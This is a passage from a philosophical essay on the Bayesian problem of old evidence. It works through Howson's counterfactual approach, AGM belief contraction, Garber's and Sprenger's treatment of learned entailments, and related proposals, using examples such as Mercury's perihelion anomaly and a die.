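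The old credence h cancels, so whatever date the physicist chooses, the procedure ends with the credences the physicist already had conditional on E. It therefore cannot be used to determine how confident to be in T after taking account of the evidence, only to estimate how much of that confidence is due to E.

That opinion does depend on h. The rise from P′(S) to P(S given E) is

(1 − h) × [P(S given E) − P(S given not-E)]

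The part in square brackets is Christensen's measure S, which Glymour's procedure multiplies by the old credence in not-E. Suppose a well-informed astronomer had a credence of 0.5 in Mercury's anomaly after Le Verrier's work, 0.8 after Newcomb's and 0.97 after Doolittle's. With a present credence of 0.3 in general relativity, the anomaly's support for the theory is 0.15, 0.06 or 0.009, respectively. The physicist has to choose one of these dates, and the choice can change the answer by a factor of more than sixteen.

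The procedure also needs credences given not-E, which an agent loses on becoming certain of E. This doesn't matter for T, which entails E and so has probability 0 given not-E, but it does matter for rivals such as Newton's theory. Newton's theory did not lead astronomers to expect the anomaly, so much of its probability used to depend on the possibility that there was no anomaly. Someone now certain of the anomaly no longer has a record of how much. The procedure can therefore reconstruct the old credence in general relativity without determining the old credences in its competitors.

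Even when this method works, it combines a past credence in E with present opinions about everything else, and perhaps nobody ever held that combination. This is an advantage for the physicist, who wanted to leave out the anomaly without returning to the other opinions of 1850. But if the physicist is using present opinions anyway, it may be simpler to ask what they would be without E.

### Taking the fact out of background knowledge

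The philosopher Colin Howson made this proposal in 1984. According to Sprenger, Howson measured the support E gives a theory by how much the agent would change its odds on the theory if it learned E now. An agent that already knows E must first remove it from its *background knowledge*, which is what the agent takes for granted when it assesses the evidence. It then compares its credence in the theory with and without E. If E is a run of coin tosses, the remaining knowledge still includes the hypotheses about the coin's bias, which give the run a definite probability.

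On this view, Glymour's result comes from using the wrong background knowledge. Xu (2025), in *The Counterfactual Strategy in Resolving the Old Evidence Problem and Its Dilemmas*, reports that Howson and his co-author Peter Urbach compared it to a proof that 3/2 equals 1, which depends on dividing by x when x equals 0.

Howson and Urbach calculated the probability of Mercury's anomaly from general relativity and the classical theory of gravitation. Suppose that without the anomaly a physicist would give general relativity a credence of 0.1 and the classical theory 0.9, and that the anomaly is certain under general relativity but has a probability of 0.001 under the classical theory. The anomaly's probability is then 0.1 + 0.0009 = 0.1009, and learning of it would raise the credence in general relativity from 0.1 to about 0.99. This matches most physicists' view of how strong the evidence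 is. However, the calculation assumes that one of the two theories is true, so it leaves out the same unknown theories as before. The starting credence of 0.1 is also counterfactual, and the physicist needs some basis for choosing it.

Unlike the search for a date, Howson's proposal is unaffected by the fact that belief in the anomaly grew over sixty years, and it lets the physicist keep modern views about light. It still has difficulty with a theory that nobody would have thought of without E. The philosopher Patrick Maher points out that a defender of the counterfactual approach can answer this difficulty by asking instead what credences the agent would have if it did not know E but did have opinions about both E and the theory.

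Maher also defends the approach against the complaint that nobody can say exactly what these credences would be. To decide whether E supports a theory at all, an agent needs to know only whether E would raise the theory's probability on every probability function the agent might have had. If E would raise it on some of these functions but not on others, it may be indeterminate whether E supports the theory.

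### What else has to go

It is harder to say what an agent should still believe after it removes E, a problem the philosopher Charles Chihara raised against Howson in 1987. An agent that is certain of E must also be certain of "E or Q", whatever Q is, so when it removes E, it must decide what credence to give "E or Q". The laws of probability require this to equal the credence in E plus the credence in Q minus the credence in "E and Q", but the agent can use that formula only if it already has the counterfactual credences it is trying to find.

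The die shows how much can depend on this. An agent that has learned that the number is low is also certain that it is "low or 5" and that it is "low or not 5". If the agent deletes only the sentence "the number is low" and keeps the other two, it has deleted nothing. A number that fits both descriptions has to be low. The agent must give up at least one of them, and the choice affects what a low number seems to show about whether the number is odd:

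| What the agent keeps | Faces still possible | Credence in odd without "low" | Credence in odd given "low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "low or 5" | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| "low or not 5" | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| neither | 1 to 6 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

If the agent keeps "low or 5", learning that the number is low counts against its being odd. If it keeps "low or not 5", learning that the number is low supports its being odd more strongly than it should. In this case, the agent should clearly give up both sentences, since it believes them only because it believes that the number is low. But it reaches this conclusion by remembering why it believes them.

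Howson (1991), in *The 'old evidence' problem*, considered such objections "easily dissolved". According to Xu, Howson's defence is that background knowledge is a list of separate items and does not include everything that follows from them. "The number is low" would be on the list and "low or 5" would not, so the agent could cross out the first without considering the second. Sprenger replies that this gives up one of the attractions of Howson's approach, which was supposed to preserve the standard Bayesian assumption that a rational agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs.

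That does not seem a serious drawback. An agent can believe all the consequences of its beliefs and still keep a list of the ones it started from. But crossing out a fact works only if the fact is on the list as a separate item. If the agent has written "the number is low and the window is open" as one item, it will forget about the window when it crosses out the number. Sometimes the fact is not on the list because it follows from other beliefs. Mercury's anomaly, which Howson treated as logically independent of the rest of what physicists knew, is the difference between the motion that astronomers observed and the motion they calculated from the pull of the other planets. It follows from the beliefs that the observations are accurate and that the calculations are correct. A physicist who wants to remove the anomaly has to doubt one of these, and either choice will affect other parts of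 astronomy.

Chen Xiaoping and other philosophers whose work Xu surveys would instead delete the old theory from the background knowledge and keep the evidence. They argue that scientists compare theories fairly only when they take neither for granted, and that an anomaly does not at first shake confidence in an established theory because scientists set the anomaly aside. This would explain how the evidence could still have a probability below 1. The account plausibly describes astronomers in the 1860s, who had reason to suspect the calculations, but it fits 1915 much less well, because Doolittle's work had by then removed the main reason for doubt.

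### What a theory of giving up beliefs can settle

Logicians have studied the removal of beliefs in general. The most influential theory is the AGM model, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier worked together on changes in legal codes. Repealing a rule is similar to removing a belief, because the rules or beliefs that remain may still imply the one removed.

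The AGM model represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes everything that follows from them. *Contraction* removes a sentence E from this set. The new set must contain only sentences from the old one, include all of its own consequences, and exclude E unless E is a logical truth. In the standard version, adding E back must also restore every belief the agent lost.

These conditions rule out some bad ways to remove a belief, but they usually leave more than one way to do it. An agent that believes the die shows a low number has excluded 4, 5 and 6. To stop believing it, the agent has to treat at least one of those faces as possible again. If it wants to lose as few beliefs as it can, it will readmit exactly one of the three. Readmitting only 5 gives the first row of the table, where a low number counts against an odd one. The agent can also readmit two faces or all three.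 In the AGM model, the agent makes this choice, and it might do so by ranking its beliefs by how reluctant it would be to give them up. The ranking is extra information that the logic doesn't determine.

Removing as much as possible is not safe either. Huber's *Subjective Probabilities as Basis for Scientific Reasoning* makes Howson and Urbach's proposal precise by defining the remaining knowledge as the weakest claim that, together with the evidence E, implies the original knowledge. That claim is "if E is true, then everything I believed is true", which leaves the agent with no beliefs about what the world is like if E is false. A physicist who removed Mercury's anomaly in this way would be sure that Mercury orbits the sun only on the condition that the anomaly is real.

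Suppose the agent with the die has also heard from a reliable friend that the number is not 6. When it sets aside the fact that the number is low, it should treat 4 and 5 as possible again, but not 6. Its credence in an odd number is then 3/5, and learning that the number is low raises it to 2/3. Without the friend's report, the credence would have risen from 1/2 to 2/3. Once the agent knows that the number is low, the report does not change its beliefs about the die, because a low number cannot be 6. Two agents could have the same credences about the die now and still need to reconstruct different earlier states, if only one of them had a separate reason to exclude 6.

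Suzuki (2005), in *The Old Evidence Problem and AGM Theory*, answers Chihara by applying contraction to probabilities. The paper shows how to construct a function that removes E from an agent's credences, so coherent candidates exist, but there are too many of them. If conditionalizing on E is to restore the agent's present credences, the contracted function must be a weighted average of those credences and some coherent credences that are certain of not-E. Any such credences will do, and so will any weights between 0 and 1. Priors A and B from the previous section are both contractions of the same final state, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

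### Beliefs that the fact led to

Other beliefs depend on E without following from it. Scientists who observe something surprising do more experiments, and Chihara asked what should happen to the results when E is removed. The results may confirm E, explain it better or reveal similar effects elsewhere. They are not logical consequences of E, so contraction need not remove them, but the scientists would not have obtained them without observing E.

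If the agent sets aside the discovery of E but keeps later calculations that confirm it, E may still be almost certain. Suppose a physicist removes Le Verrier's discovery of the anomaly from her beliefs but keeps Newcomb's and Doolittle's calculations, and the probability of the anomaly falls only to 0.9. Learning about the anomaly could then multiply the probability of general relativity by at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Howson accepted this kind of result and, according to Xu, held that E really does give the new theory little support if the remaining knowledge already makes E probable. That is reasonable if an older theory predicts E, but much less convincing if E is probable only because several people have measured it.

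So the physicist should probably remove the later results as well. Pregel argues that this leaves two unsatisfactory options. The physicist can return to what scientists believed in 1859, just before anyone observed E, but those beliefs were nothing like Einstein's in 1915. Or the physicist can construct an alternative history in which science developed as far as 1915 without anyone discovering the anomaly, but this seems impossible in practice.

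Van Fraassen (1988), in *The problem of old evidence*, gives reasons to think the alternative history would be hard to write. Astronomers could have missed the anomaly only if science in the preceding century had been considerably different. Either politics and the economy would have had to take another course, or science would have had to develop differently under the same political and economic conditions. It is hard to be confident that scientists in such a world would have taken Einstein seriously or seen what his theory implied about the planets. Moving Einstein back to the nineteenth century does not help because, van Fraassen suspects, Einstein's contemporaries there would have misunderstood him.

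These difficulties arise from taking "what the agent would believe" literally, as a question about how its life would have gone. Maher gives a simpler example. A novelist named Schreiber writes popular books and thinks their popularity is evidence that they are important. He knows that unsuccessful novelists often console themselves by thinking that the public has terrible taste and that nothing of value can be popular. He considers this irrational, but he realizes that he would think the same if he did not know his own books were popular. On his counterfactual credences, then, popularity would be no evidence of importance. Schreiber is surely right to ignore those credences. He wants to know what his present standards imply when he leaves out one fact, and he has no reason to adopt the standards he would have had if he had not known that fact.

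Sprenger uses this freer kind of counterfactual. The relevant credences are those of a scientist who understands the theories and what they imply for observations, but who does not know the full record of observations. Scientists often reason this way when they review a paper and ask how probable the data would be if the theory were true and how probable if it were false. They can do this without imagining a world in which nobody collected the data.

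Pregel accepts that these judgments are easy when the hypotheses are narrow and statistical, such as those about a loaded die. For a case like Mercury, he thinks the defence depends on an empirical claim. Scientists may well have ways of setting known data aside, but someone needs to find out how these work and whether they are Bayesian. This seems a fair criticism of anyone who claims to have derived the numbers, but it does not show that the judgments are worthless. A reviewer can be justified in thinking that an observation would be very surprising under Newton's theory without being able to describe a complete set of credences for a physicist who had never heard of the observation.

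### Howson changes his mind

Howson rejected the counterfactual approach more than thirty years after proposing it. He had been a leading *subjective Bayesian*, someone who treats probabilities as an agent's own degrees of belief and requires little of them beyond coherence. According to Error Statistics' *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson* (2017), the blog's author was so surprised that she wrote to ask him whether it was true, and it was.

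In *Putting on the Garber Style*, Howson (2017) raises two objections to removing known evidence from an agent's beliefs. First, the evidence may be too entangled with other knowledge to remove cleanly, as his textbook with Urbach had already conceded. Second, he argues that even when the evidence can be removed cleanly, the approach is incoherent for a subjective Bayesian, whose probabilities have to match what the agent believes now. An agent that knows about Mercury's anomaly is certain of it, so it is not entitled to the premise that the anomaly's probability is below 1. Howson calls an argument from this premise "valid but not sound".

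To support this, Howson appeals to scoring rules, which penalize forecasts according to how far they are from the truth. One common rule squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. Under this rule, an agent expects the lowest penalty when it reports exactly what it believes. An agent that is certain of E expects no penalty if it reports 1, but a penalty of 0.8 squared, or 0.64, if it reports 0.2.

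The obvious reply is that the agent can calculate with a probability function without believing what it implies, just as a mathematician can assume a claim is false to see what follows. A physicist who works out that the anomaly would raise a credence of 0.1 in general relativity to 0.99 has learned something true about a particular probability function, but has not made a forecast. The scoring rule would matter if the physicist had to report 0.1009 as an opinion about the anomaly, or bet on it, but measuring support requires neither. Howson's charge of incoherence is therefore too strong, because it applies to an agent that holds the counterfactual credences, and the proposal does not need such an agent. Whether it can be rational to act on credences one does not hold is a separate question, and the important one for Omega's gambler.

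Howson also calls the strategy ad hoc, and this complaint is harder to answer. If the physicist need not believe the function, it is unclear why this function, rather than another that gives a different answer, measures the support that the anomaly gives to general relativity. Van Fraassen considers where a suitable alternative might come from. Two sets of functions are easy to define, but neither identifies the one the agent wants. The set of all coherent probability functions is far too large, since it includes functions on which E supports T and functions on which it does not. The functions that the agent could reach from its present state by updating all give E a probability of 1.

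Huber similarly objects that the counterfactual approach does not explain how the agent determines its counterfactual credences or how they relate to its actual ones. Huber's alternative compares the agent's present credence in a theory with its initial one. But a subjective Bayesian may start from almost any credences, so one can get almost any degree of support by choosing a suitable starting point. Howson eventually responded by giving up the subjective theory and making probabilities depend on stated information instead of anyone's beliefs.

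One can accept the complaint without giving up the counterfactual approach altogether. The complaint is fair when an agent has to choose a function and nothing in its situation favours one over another, but it does not apply to the case of three coin flips, where everyone who understands the setup will calculate with the same numbers. The approach needs a way to tell these cases apart.

### When a fact can be taken out cleanly

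A reasonable test is whether two people who know the agent's present credences, and how it came to have them, would have to arrive at the same earlier state. They must be able to identify which of the agent's other beliefs depend on the learned fact E, either because they follow from E or because the agent would not have formed them without it. After they remove those beliefs, what remains must determine how probable E was and what the agent should believe if E is false. They can then check the result by conditionalizing on E and restoring the beliefs that depended on it. If this does not produce the agent's present credences, they have removed too much or too little, or changed something else.

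The die example passes this test if the agent remembers whether a friend told it that the number was not 6. If it doesn't remember, its earlier credence in an odd number could have been either 1/2 or 3/5, and it cannot tell which from its present beliefs about the die.

Omega's gambler also passes, but must set aside more than the result of the toss. Omega asks for the $100 only if the coin lands tails, so a gambler who still takes account of the request will remain certain of tails. The rules of the game state exactly when Omega asks for money, so the gambler can see that the request depends on the toss and set it aside too. Because the coin is fair, heads and tails then each have a probability of 1/2.

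The gambler's reconstructed credences should include the rules of the game, even if the gambler knows them only because the coin landed tails. Suppose Omega never mentions the game to people whose coin lands heads. A gambler who had not learned that the coin landed tails would then know nothing about the game and have no view on whether to pay, so the credences the gambler would have had are no help. The gambler needs credences that include the rules but leave out the result of the toss, and can construct them because the rules are true however the coin lands.

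The answer for a judge who has read an unlawfully obtained confession depends on the rest of the evidence. If the other witnesses came forward independently, the judge can consider their testimony alone. If the police used the confession to find the knife, the judge also has to decide whether to disregard the knife. The judge might be able to settle that question with a rule of evidence, but not by consulting credences.

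The physicist cannot recover a complete set of credences, because too much of the astronomy of 1915 depended on the anomaly and nobody can say how probable it would have been under theories that no one had proposed. But the physicist can still work out whether the anomaly supports general relativity. If the theory entails the anomaly, then learning about the anomaly divides the theory's probability by the anomaly's prior probability. The theory therefore becomes more probable, as long as its probability was not zero and the anomaly was not already certain. This holds for every acceptable way of removing the anomaly, but the amount of support varies. If the anomaly would otherwise have had a probability of 0.9, it makes the theory about 1.1 times as probable, and if 0.1, ten times as probable.

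## Setting aside a proof or a new theory

The physicist can draw this last conclusion only by knowing that general relativity entails the anomaly, which Einstein did not know until he had done the calculation. To recover an opinion from before November 1915, a physicist would have to set the calculation aside too. Because the calculation is mathematics, it is harder to set aside coherently than the result of a coin toss.

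Before a coin lands, an agent can divide its credence between heads and tails, because the coin could land either way. But if a theory T entails E, it does so necessarily, and any credence in the entailment below 1 exposes the agent to a sure loss. An agent with a credence of 0.2 would sell a promise to pay $1 if T entails E for 20 cents, and would lose 80 cents whatever the world was like. A logically omniscient agent therefore has no coherent earlier state in which it did not know that T entails E. It also cannot use the averaging formula to work backward, because it never had any credences given that T does not entail E.

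### Treating an entailment as a claim like any other

In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, Garber blames the dynamic problem of old evidence on the idealization of logical omniscience. He finds it absurd that a Bayesian is allowed not to know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds but must know the smallest prime above a million.

One remedy would be to let an agent that discovers the entailment raise P(E given T) to 1 and then adjust its other credences until they are coherent. Garber rejects this because it changes nothing when E is old evidence, since an agent already certain of E has P(E given T) = 1 before it discovers the entailment.

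He prefers to let the agent conditionalize on the entailment, which requires that the agent's earlier credence in it was below 1. To allow this, he stops treating a Bayesian agent as a scientific robot whose language can express everything, and compares the agent to a pocket calculator that handles one problem at a time. The user enters only the sentences that matter to the problem. One of them is R, which the user understands as "T entails E" but the calculator treats as a basic sentence with no internal structure. For the calculator, any assignment of true or false to the basic sentences is a possible state of the world. R is false in some of these states, so a credence of 0.2 in R no longer guarantees a loss.

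Garber adds one requirement so that R behaves somewhat like an entailment. It must obey *modus ponens*, the rule that T and "T entails E" together yield E:

P(T and R and E) = P(T and R)

The agent therefore gives no credence to the combination of T, R and not-E. Garber proves that, apart from some trivial cases, whatever credences between 0 and 1 the agent has in T and in R, infinitely many probability functions agree with them, make E certain, obey modus ponens and make T more probable given R. In his example, E is certain and the agent's other credences are as follows.

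| | R | not-R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| not-T | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The agent's credence in T is 0.4. It rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 when the agent learns R, although the agent knew E all along. The agent can also undo this discovery like any other. If it has stored its earlier credences in R (0.4) and in T given not-R (1/6), the averaging formula gives 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.4.

The theorem shows that suitable credences exist, but not that anyone has them or should. If the top row is changed to 0.06 and 0.34 and the bottom row to 0.34 and 0.26, the agent still has a credence of 0.4 in T and 0.4 in R, is still certain of E and still obeys modus ponens, but learning R now lowers the credence in T to 0.15. Garber acknowledges that someone would have to check the historical cases to see whether the scientists had suitable credences. He expects that they did, but calls this an intuition.

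In *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, Eells argues that Garber draws the line between known and unknown logic in the wrong place. Garber's agent must still be certain of every truth that depends only on how "and", "or" and "not" combine the basic sentences, however complex. Yet it may doubt "everything that is F is F", because that sentence also counts as basic. Eells suggests that whether a rational agent has to notice a logical truth should depend on how complex that truth is, but does not offer a measure of complexity.

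Van Fraassen objects that obeying modus ponens is not enough to make R mean "T entails E", because the claim that T and E are both true also obeys it, and learning that claim is not a discovery about logic. An obvious further requirement is conditional proof, the rule that T entails E if assuming T always leads to E. In van Fraassen's version, the agent must be certain of R if "T and not-E" has a credence of 0 however the agent updates. But an agent that is certain of E already gives "T and not-E" a credence of 0, and updating cannot raise it. The agent would therefore already have to be certain of R, and Glymour's problem would return. The only solution van Fraassen sees is to test R against credences on which E is still uncertain, such as those the agent might have had without the old evidence.

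This shows that the agent's credences alone cannot determine what R means. Garber can accept that, since on his account the user supplies the meanings of both R and E. A physicist can understand what it would take for general relativity to entail the anomaly without consulting any credences. But van Fraassen is right that the theorem would still hold if R had nothing to do with entailment, so something else must explain why discovering an entailment should count in favour of a theory.

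### When the discovery favours the theory

Jeffrey offered an explanation in the same 1983 volume. His main condition is that learning that T settles whether E is true, without yet learning which way, should not make the agent less confident in T. Since the agent knows that E is true, T is refuted if it entails not-E. The credence in T given that it settles the question is therefore an average of P(T given R) and 0. If that average is no lower than P(T), then P(T given R) must be higher than P(T).

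The philosopher John Earman noticed that this condition is hard to satisfy. Suppose the agent thinks T is as likely to entail E as to entail not-E. The average is then half of P(T given R), so discovering R must at least double the credence in T. Eells points out that a theory with a credence of 0.6 could not satisfy the condition, because its probability would have to rise to at least 1.2.

Jeffrey supported the condition with the example of Newton, who was convinced that his theory of gravitation would bear on the tides before he knew what it implied about them. Sprenger replies that this conviction was a good reason to work on the theory but a poor reason to believe it, because a theory that makes more definite claims has more ways to be wrong.

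Earman considered two replacements. One requires T to be more probable given that it entails E than given that it settles nothing about E, which is close to what Jeffrey was trying to prove. The other requires the agent to be certain from the start that T settles whether E is true. Einstein was not in that position even when he published, since he had no proof that his solution to the equations was the only one that fitted the conditions.

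Eells also shows that a discovery can strongly support a theory when Jeffrey's condition fails. He imagines a pessimistic investigator who suspects that Einstein's equations have precise consequences for Mercury and expects them to be wrong. Suppose the investigator has a credence of 0.1 that the equations entail the observed motion, 0.5 that they entail a different motion and 0.4 that they entail no specific motion. The investigator's credence in the theory is 0.8 in the first case, 0 in the second and 0.4 in the third, which gives a weighted average of 0.24. Learning that the equations entail a specific motion lowers this credence to 0.08/0.6, or about 0.13. Learning that the motion is the observed one then raises it to 0.8.

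### Sprenger's theorem

Sprenger's conditions do not require the agent to welcome a theory merely for making definite claims. They are:

- P(E given T and R) = 1. If T is true and entails E, then E is certain.
- P(E given not-T and R) = P(E given not-T and not-R) > 0. If T is false, it makes no difference to E whether T would have entailed it, and E might still be true.
- P(E given T and not-R) < [P(not-R given not-T) / P(R given not-T)] × [P(R given T) / P(not-R given T)]. If T is true but does not entail E, the probability of E must be below a certain threshold.

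Sprenger illustrates the condition about a false T with a man whose employer has refused him leave for a ski trip. If the man mentions that he would have bought a winter jacket for the trip, his listeners' confidence that he will buy one should not change. The threshold in the last condition is 1 if R is equally probable whether or not T is true, and lower if R is less probable when T is true.

From these conditions Sprenger proves that

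P(T given E and R) > P(T given E)

Suppose T has a probability of 0.3, and R has a probability of 0.2 whether or not T is true. E is certain if T and R both hold, and otherwise has a probability of 0.3.

| | Probability | Probability of E in this case | Probability with E |
|---|---|---|---|
| T and R | 0.06 | 1 | 0.060 |
| T and not-R | 0.24 | 0.3 | 0.072 |
| not-T and R | 0.14 | 0.3 | 0.042 |
| not-T and not-R | 0.56 | 0.3 | 0.168 |

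The last column adds up to P(E) = 0.342. Someone who knows E but not R has a credence in T of (0.060 + 0.072)/0.342, or about 0.39. If this person then learns R, only the T-and-R and not-T-and-R rows remain, and the credence in T rises to 0.060/0.102, or about 0.59. Someone who learned R without knowing E would stay at 0.3, because R alone is not evidence for or against T.

The threshold condition looks like the weak point. Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, object that an agent may be almost certain of E for reasons unconnected with T. For example, someone sitting at a desk may be very confident that it is sunny outside while knowing that sitting there has no bearing on the weather. Such confidence can violate the condition if R is even slightly less probable when T is true. With P(R given T) = 0.19 and P(R given not-T) = 0.20, the threshold is about 0.94. If E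 has a probability of 0.95 when T is true and does not entail E, then learning R makes T slightly less probable.

There is a reason why the condition and the conclusion fail together. Write r for P(R given T), s for P(R given not-T) and x for P(E given T and not-R). Once the other conditions are in place, Bayes' theorem implies that R favours T for someone who knows E exactly when

r + x(1 − r) < r/s

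Solving this for x gives the threshold condition, so the condition is equivalent to the conclusion, given the other two conditions. Sprenger objects that Earman, in one of his conditions, assumes nearly what he means to prove. The same objection applies here. The condition is still useful because we can use it to see what to check. The discovery supports the theory if R is no less probable when T is true and E would not have been certain without the entailment.

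Sprenger's probabilities belong to his imagined scientist, who lacks the full record of observations and must now also reason imperfectly, since a perfect logician would already know R. They cannot be Einstein's credences from 1915, because Einstein was certain of E, and with P(E) = 1 the condition about a false T would hold trivially. Eva and Hartmann doubt that this description of the scientist picks out one set of credences. Cosmologists who know the same principles and data disagree about how probable the data make dark matter.

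### An insight among people who already knew

Pregel's objection that Einstein already knew about the anomaly applies to this imagined scientist, and making the scientist almost certain of E does not answer it. Pregel shows that if P(E) is 1 − ε, where ε is small, and neither E nor R has much bearing on T by itself, learning R can raise the credence in T by at most about ε/(1 − ε), which is 0.01 when P(E) is 0.99. In the worked example, changing the three values of 0.3 in the table to about 0.989 makes P(E) equal to 0.99, and learning R then raises the credence in T only from 0.300 to 0.302, a far smaller effect than Einstein's discovery had.

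The objection is correct about the theorem as Sprenger presents it, but the theorem would connect to Einstein if we also assumed that his actual credences were those of the imagined scientist after conditionalizing on E. In the example, he would then have been certain of E, with a credence of 0.39 in T and 0.30 in R, and learning R would have raised his credence in T to 0.59. Pregel considers this reply and argues that Glymour's result would then apply to the imagined scientist too. But Glymour's result is that conditionalizing on E changes nothing once E is certain. Learning R can still change the credence in T, as it does in the example.

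This also explains why the bound on the gain does not apply. The bound assumes that R by itself has almost no bearing on T, but R matters a great deal to T for someone who knows E. In the example, such a person gives R a probability of 0.060/0.132, or 0.45, if T is true and 0.042/0.210, or 0.20, if T is false. Pregel notes that as P(E) approaches 1, Sprenger's threshold condition comes to require that R be more probable if T is true than if it is false, which Pregel finds odd. The requirement seems reasonable for someone who knows E. Since E is true, only a false theory can entail that E is false, so a theory that turns out to entail E has passed a test that a false one might have failed.

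Explaining Einstein's change of mind requires an earlier state that lacks R, which Garber's way of treating R provides. E can stay among his beliefs, because the cases in which E is false play no part in the move from 0.39 to 0.59.

Howson thinks the whole approach misdescribes what happened. He finds it bizarre that a truth of pure mathematics should confirm a theory about the physical world. He also points out that nearly all physicists, including Einstein, took the motion of Mercury itself to be the evidence. Learning the entailment made them more confident, but a cause of belief need not be evidence for it, since a drug might have had the same effect.

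In the worked example, both sides seem partly right. For a scientist who does not know whether T entails E, E has a probability of 0.44 if T is true and 0.3 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. Once the scientist knows that T does entail E, the ratio is 1/0.3, or about 3.3. So the discovery corrects an underestimate of how strongly E supports T. Howson can therefore say that the anomaly is the evidence for the theory, and Garber can say that Einstein changed his mind because he learned of the entailment. It is also less strange than Howson suggests for arithmetic to affect an opinion about the world. A detective who knows when a suspect left home and how far away the crime was may become more suspicious after working out that the suspect had time to get there.

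### Explanations and rival explanations

Many theories explain evidence without strictly entailing it. Hartmann and Fitelson (2015), in *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, therefore relax Garber's assumptions. They replace R with two claims: X, that T adequately explains E, and Y, that T's best competitor does. They then compare how probable T is in four situations:

- T is more probable if it alone explains E than if neither theory does.
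- T is more probable if it alone explains E than if only the competitor does.
- T is more probable if both explain E than if only the competitor does.
- T is at least as probable if both explain E as if neither does.

Together these conditions imply that learning X raises the credence in T. The proof is simple, because T is at least as probable in every situation where X is true as in any situation where X is false. The conditions apply to a scientist who is already certain of E, so nobody has to construct counterfactual credences.

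Eva and Hartmann regard this as the best of the earlier proposals, but they find that the four conditions allow T to lose credence when a scientist learns that T explains E and its competitor does not. Suppose a scientist is nearly sure that both theories explain E, and gives T a credence of 0.9 if both do but only 0.5 if T alone does. Those numbers can satisfy all four conditions, yet learning that only T explains E would make the scientist less confident in T. Eva and Hartmann fix this by requiring T to be equally probable whether both theories explain E or neither does.

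They then suggest that a single claim is enough: A, that T is the only available theory that adequately explains E. Astronomers had proposed other explanations of Mercury's motion, such as Le Verrier's undiscovered planet Vulcan and a ring of matter around the sun, but by 1915 none was a serious competitor. If several good theories had explained the anomaly, Einstein's calculation would have impressed people much less.

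Eva and Hartmann assume only that T is more probable if A is true than if it is false. The scientist becomes more confident of A without becoming certain, and Jeffrey's rule carries the change over to T:

rise in T = [P(T given A) − P(T given not-A)] × (rise in A)

If T has a probability of 0.8 given A and 0.2 given not-A, and the credence in A rises from 0.3 to 0.7, then the credence in T rises by 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, from 0.38 to 0.62. As with the voice on the recording, a note of the old credence in A (0.3) is enough to reverse the change.

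But the model assumes the rise in credence in A without explaining why a proof should produce it, which is what logical omniscience made puzzling. Eva and Hartmann also acknowledge that whether scientists hold definite credences in claims like A is an empirical question. Replacing entailment with explanation has critics too. Sprenger has a second theorem for theories that make E very probable without entailing it, and *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that his extension and Hartmann and Fitelson's are either unsound or under-motivated.

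### Theories that nobody had thought of

All these proposals assume that the scientist already has a credence in T. Nobody had a credence in general relativity before Einstein formulated it, so there is no old credence to recover. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, represent this situation with a *catch-all*, the hypothesis that none of the theories proposed so far is true. Their approach, open-minded Bayesianism, adds a second updating rule to conditionalization. When someone proposes a new theory, the agent divides the catch-all into that theory and a smaller catch-all, and keeps the ratios between credences in the older theories.

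Suppose that before E was known, a physicist had a credence of 0.8 in Newton's theory and 0.2 in the catch-all. On hearing of the new theory T, the physicist moves 0.05 from the catch-all to T, leaving 0.15 in the catch-all. To set T aside again, the physicist moves the 0.05 back. This is simple as long as thinking of T has not changed the physicist's opinion of anything else.

The effect of learning E is harder to determine. Suppose Newton's theory gives E a probability of 0.1. The catch-all gives E no definite probability because it does not specify what the world is like, so Wenmackers and Romeijn characterize it by sets of probability assignments. If the probability of E given the original catch-all could be anything from 0 to 1, learning E before T was proposed would have left the physicist's credence in Newton's theory anywhere between 0.29 and 1.

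Comparing T with Newton's theory avoids this problem. If T entails E, then E multiplies the odds on T against Newton's theory by 1/0.1 = 10, from 1:16 to 10:16, whatever the catch-all implies about E. So the physicist can use the old evidence to compare two theories even without being able to determine their absolute probabilities.

The weak point is the 0.05, because a physicist who already knows E has to choose a credence for T as if E were unknown. Howson regards this as the counterfactual approach under another name. He notes that the two philosophers grant that their method might be called reverse-engineering the priors.

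Hindsight can lead an agent to favor a false theory. Suppose someone watches a fair coin land 20 times and then proposes that it was bound to land in that sequence. The new theory gives the results a probability of 1, while the hypothesis of a fair coin gives them a probability of about one in a million. Unless the agent's initial credence in the new theory is less than about a millionth, the agent will end up considering it more probable than the true hypothesis. After the next toss proves it wrong, someone can propose another like it.

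*On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's rules do not preserve the usual Bayesian guarantee that the agent's predictions will eventually merge with those of the true hypothesis. It offers a "forward-looking" version that restores a form of the guarantee. In this version, the agent treats a new theory as if it had given past data the same probability that the agent gave them at the time, so old data cannot favour the new theory over the agent's previous opinions.

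That protects the agent from theories made to fit the data, but it also removes the support that Mercury's anomaly gives general relativity, which the physicist wanted to assess. In Sprenger's approach, learning R adds nothing if someone designed T to account for E, because R is then already certain given E, but it can add a great deal if the entailment comes as a surprise, as it did to Einstein.

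### Credences that run ahead of proof

Garber's agent may give an unproved entailment any credence between 0 and 1, and nothing in the model makes one choice more reasonable than another. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed *logical induction*, an algorithm for choosing such credences. It assigns credences to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and revises those credences as a separate program produces more theorems.

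The algorithm treats credences as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a credence of 0.2 means the share costs 20 cents. The algorithm simulates traders who look for mispriced shares. One might buy cheap shares in a statement because every earlier statement of the same form turned out true. At each stage the algorithm simulates more traders, limits their budgets and looks for prices at which their combined trades could gain almost nothing, whichever statements turn out true.

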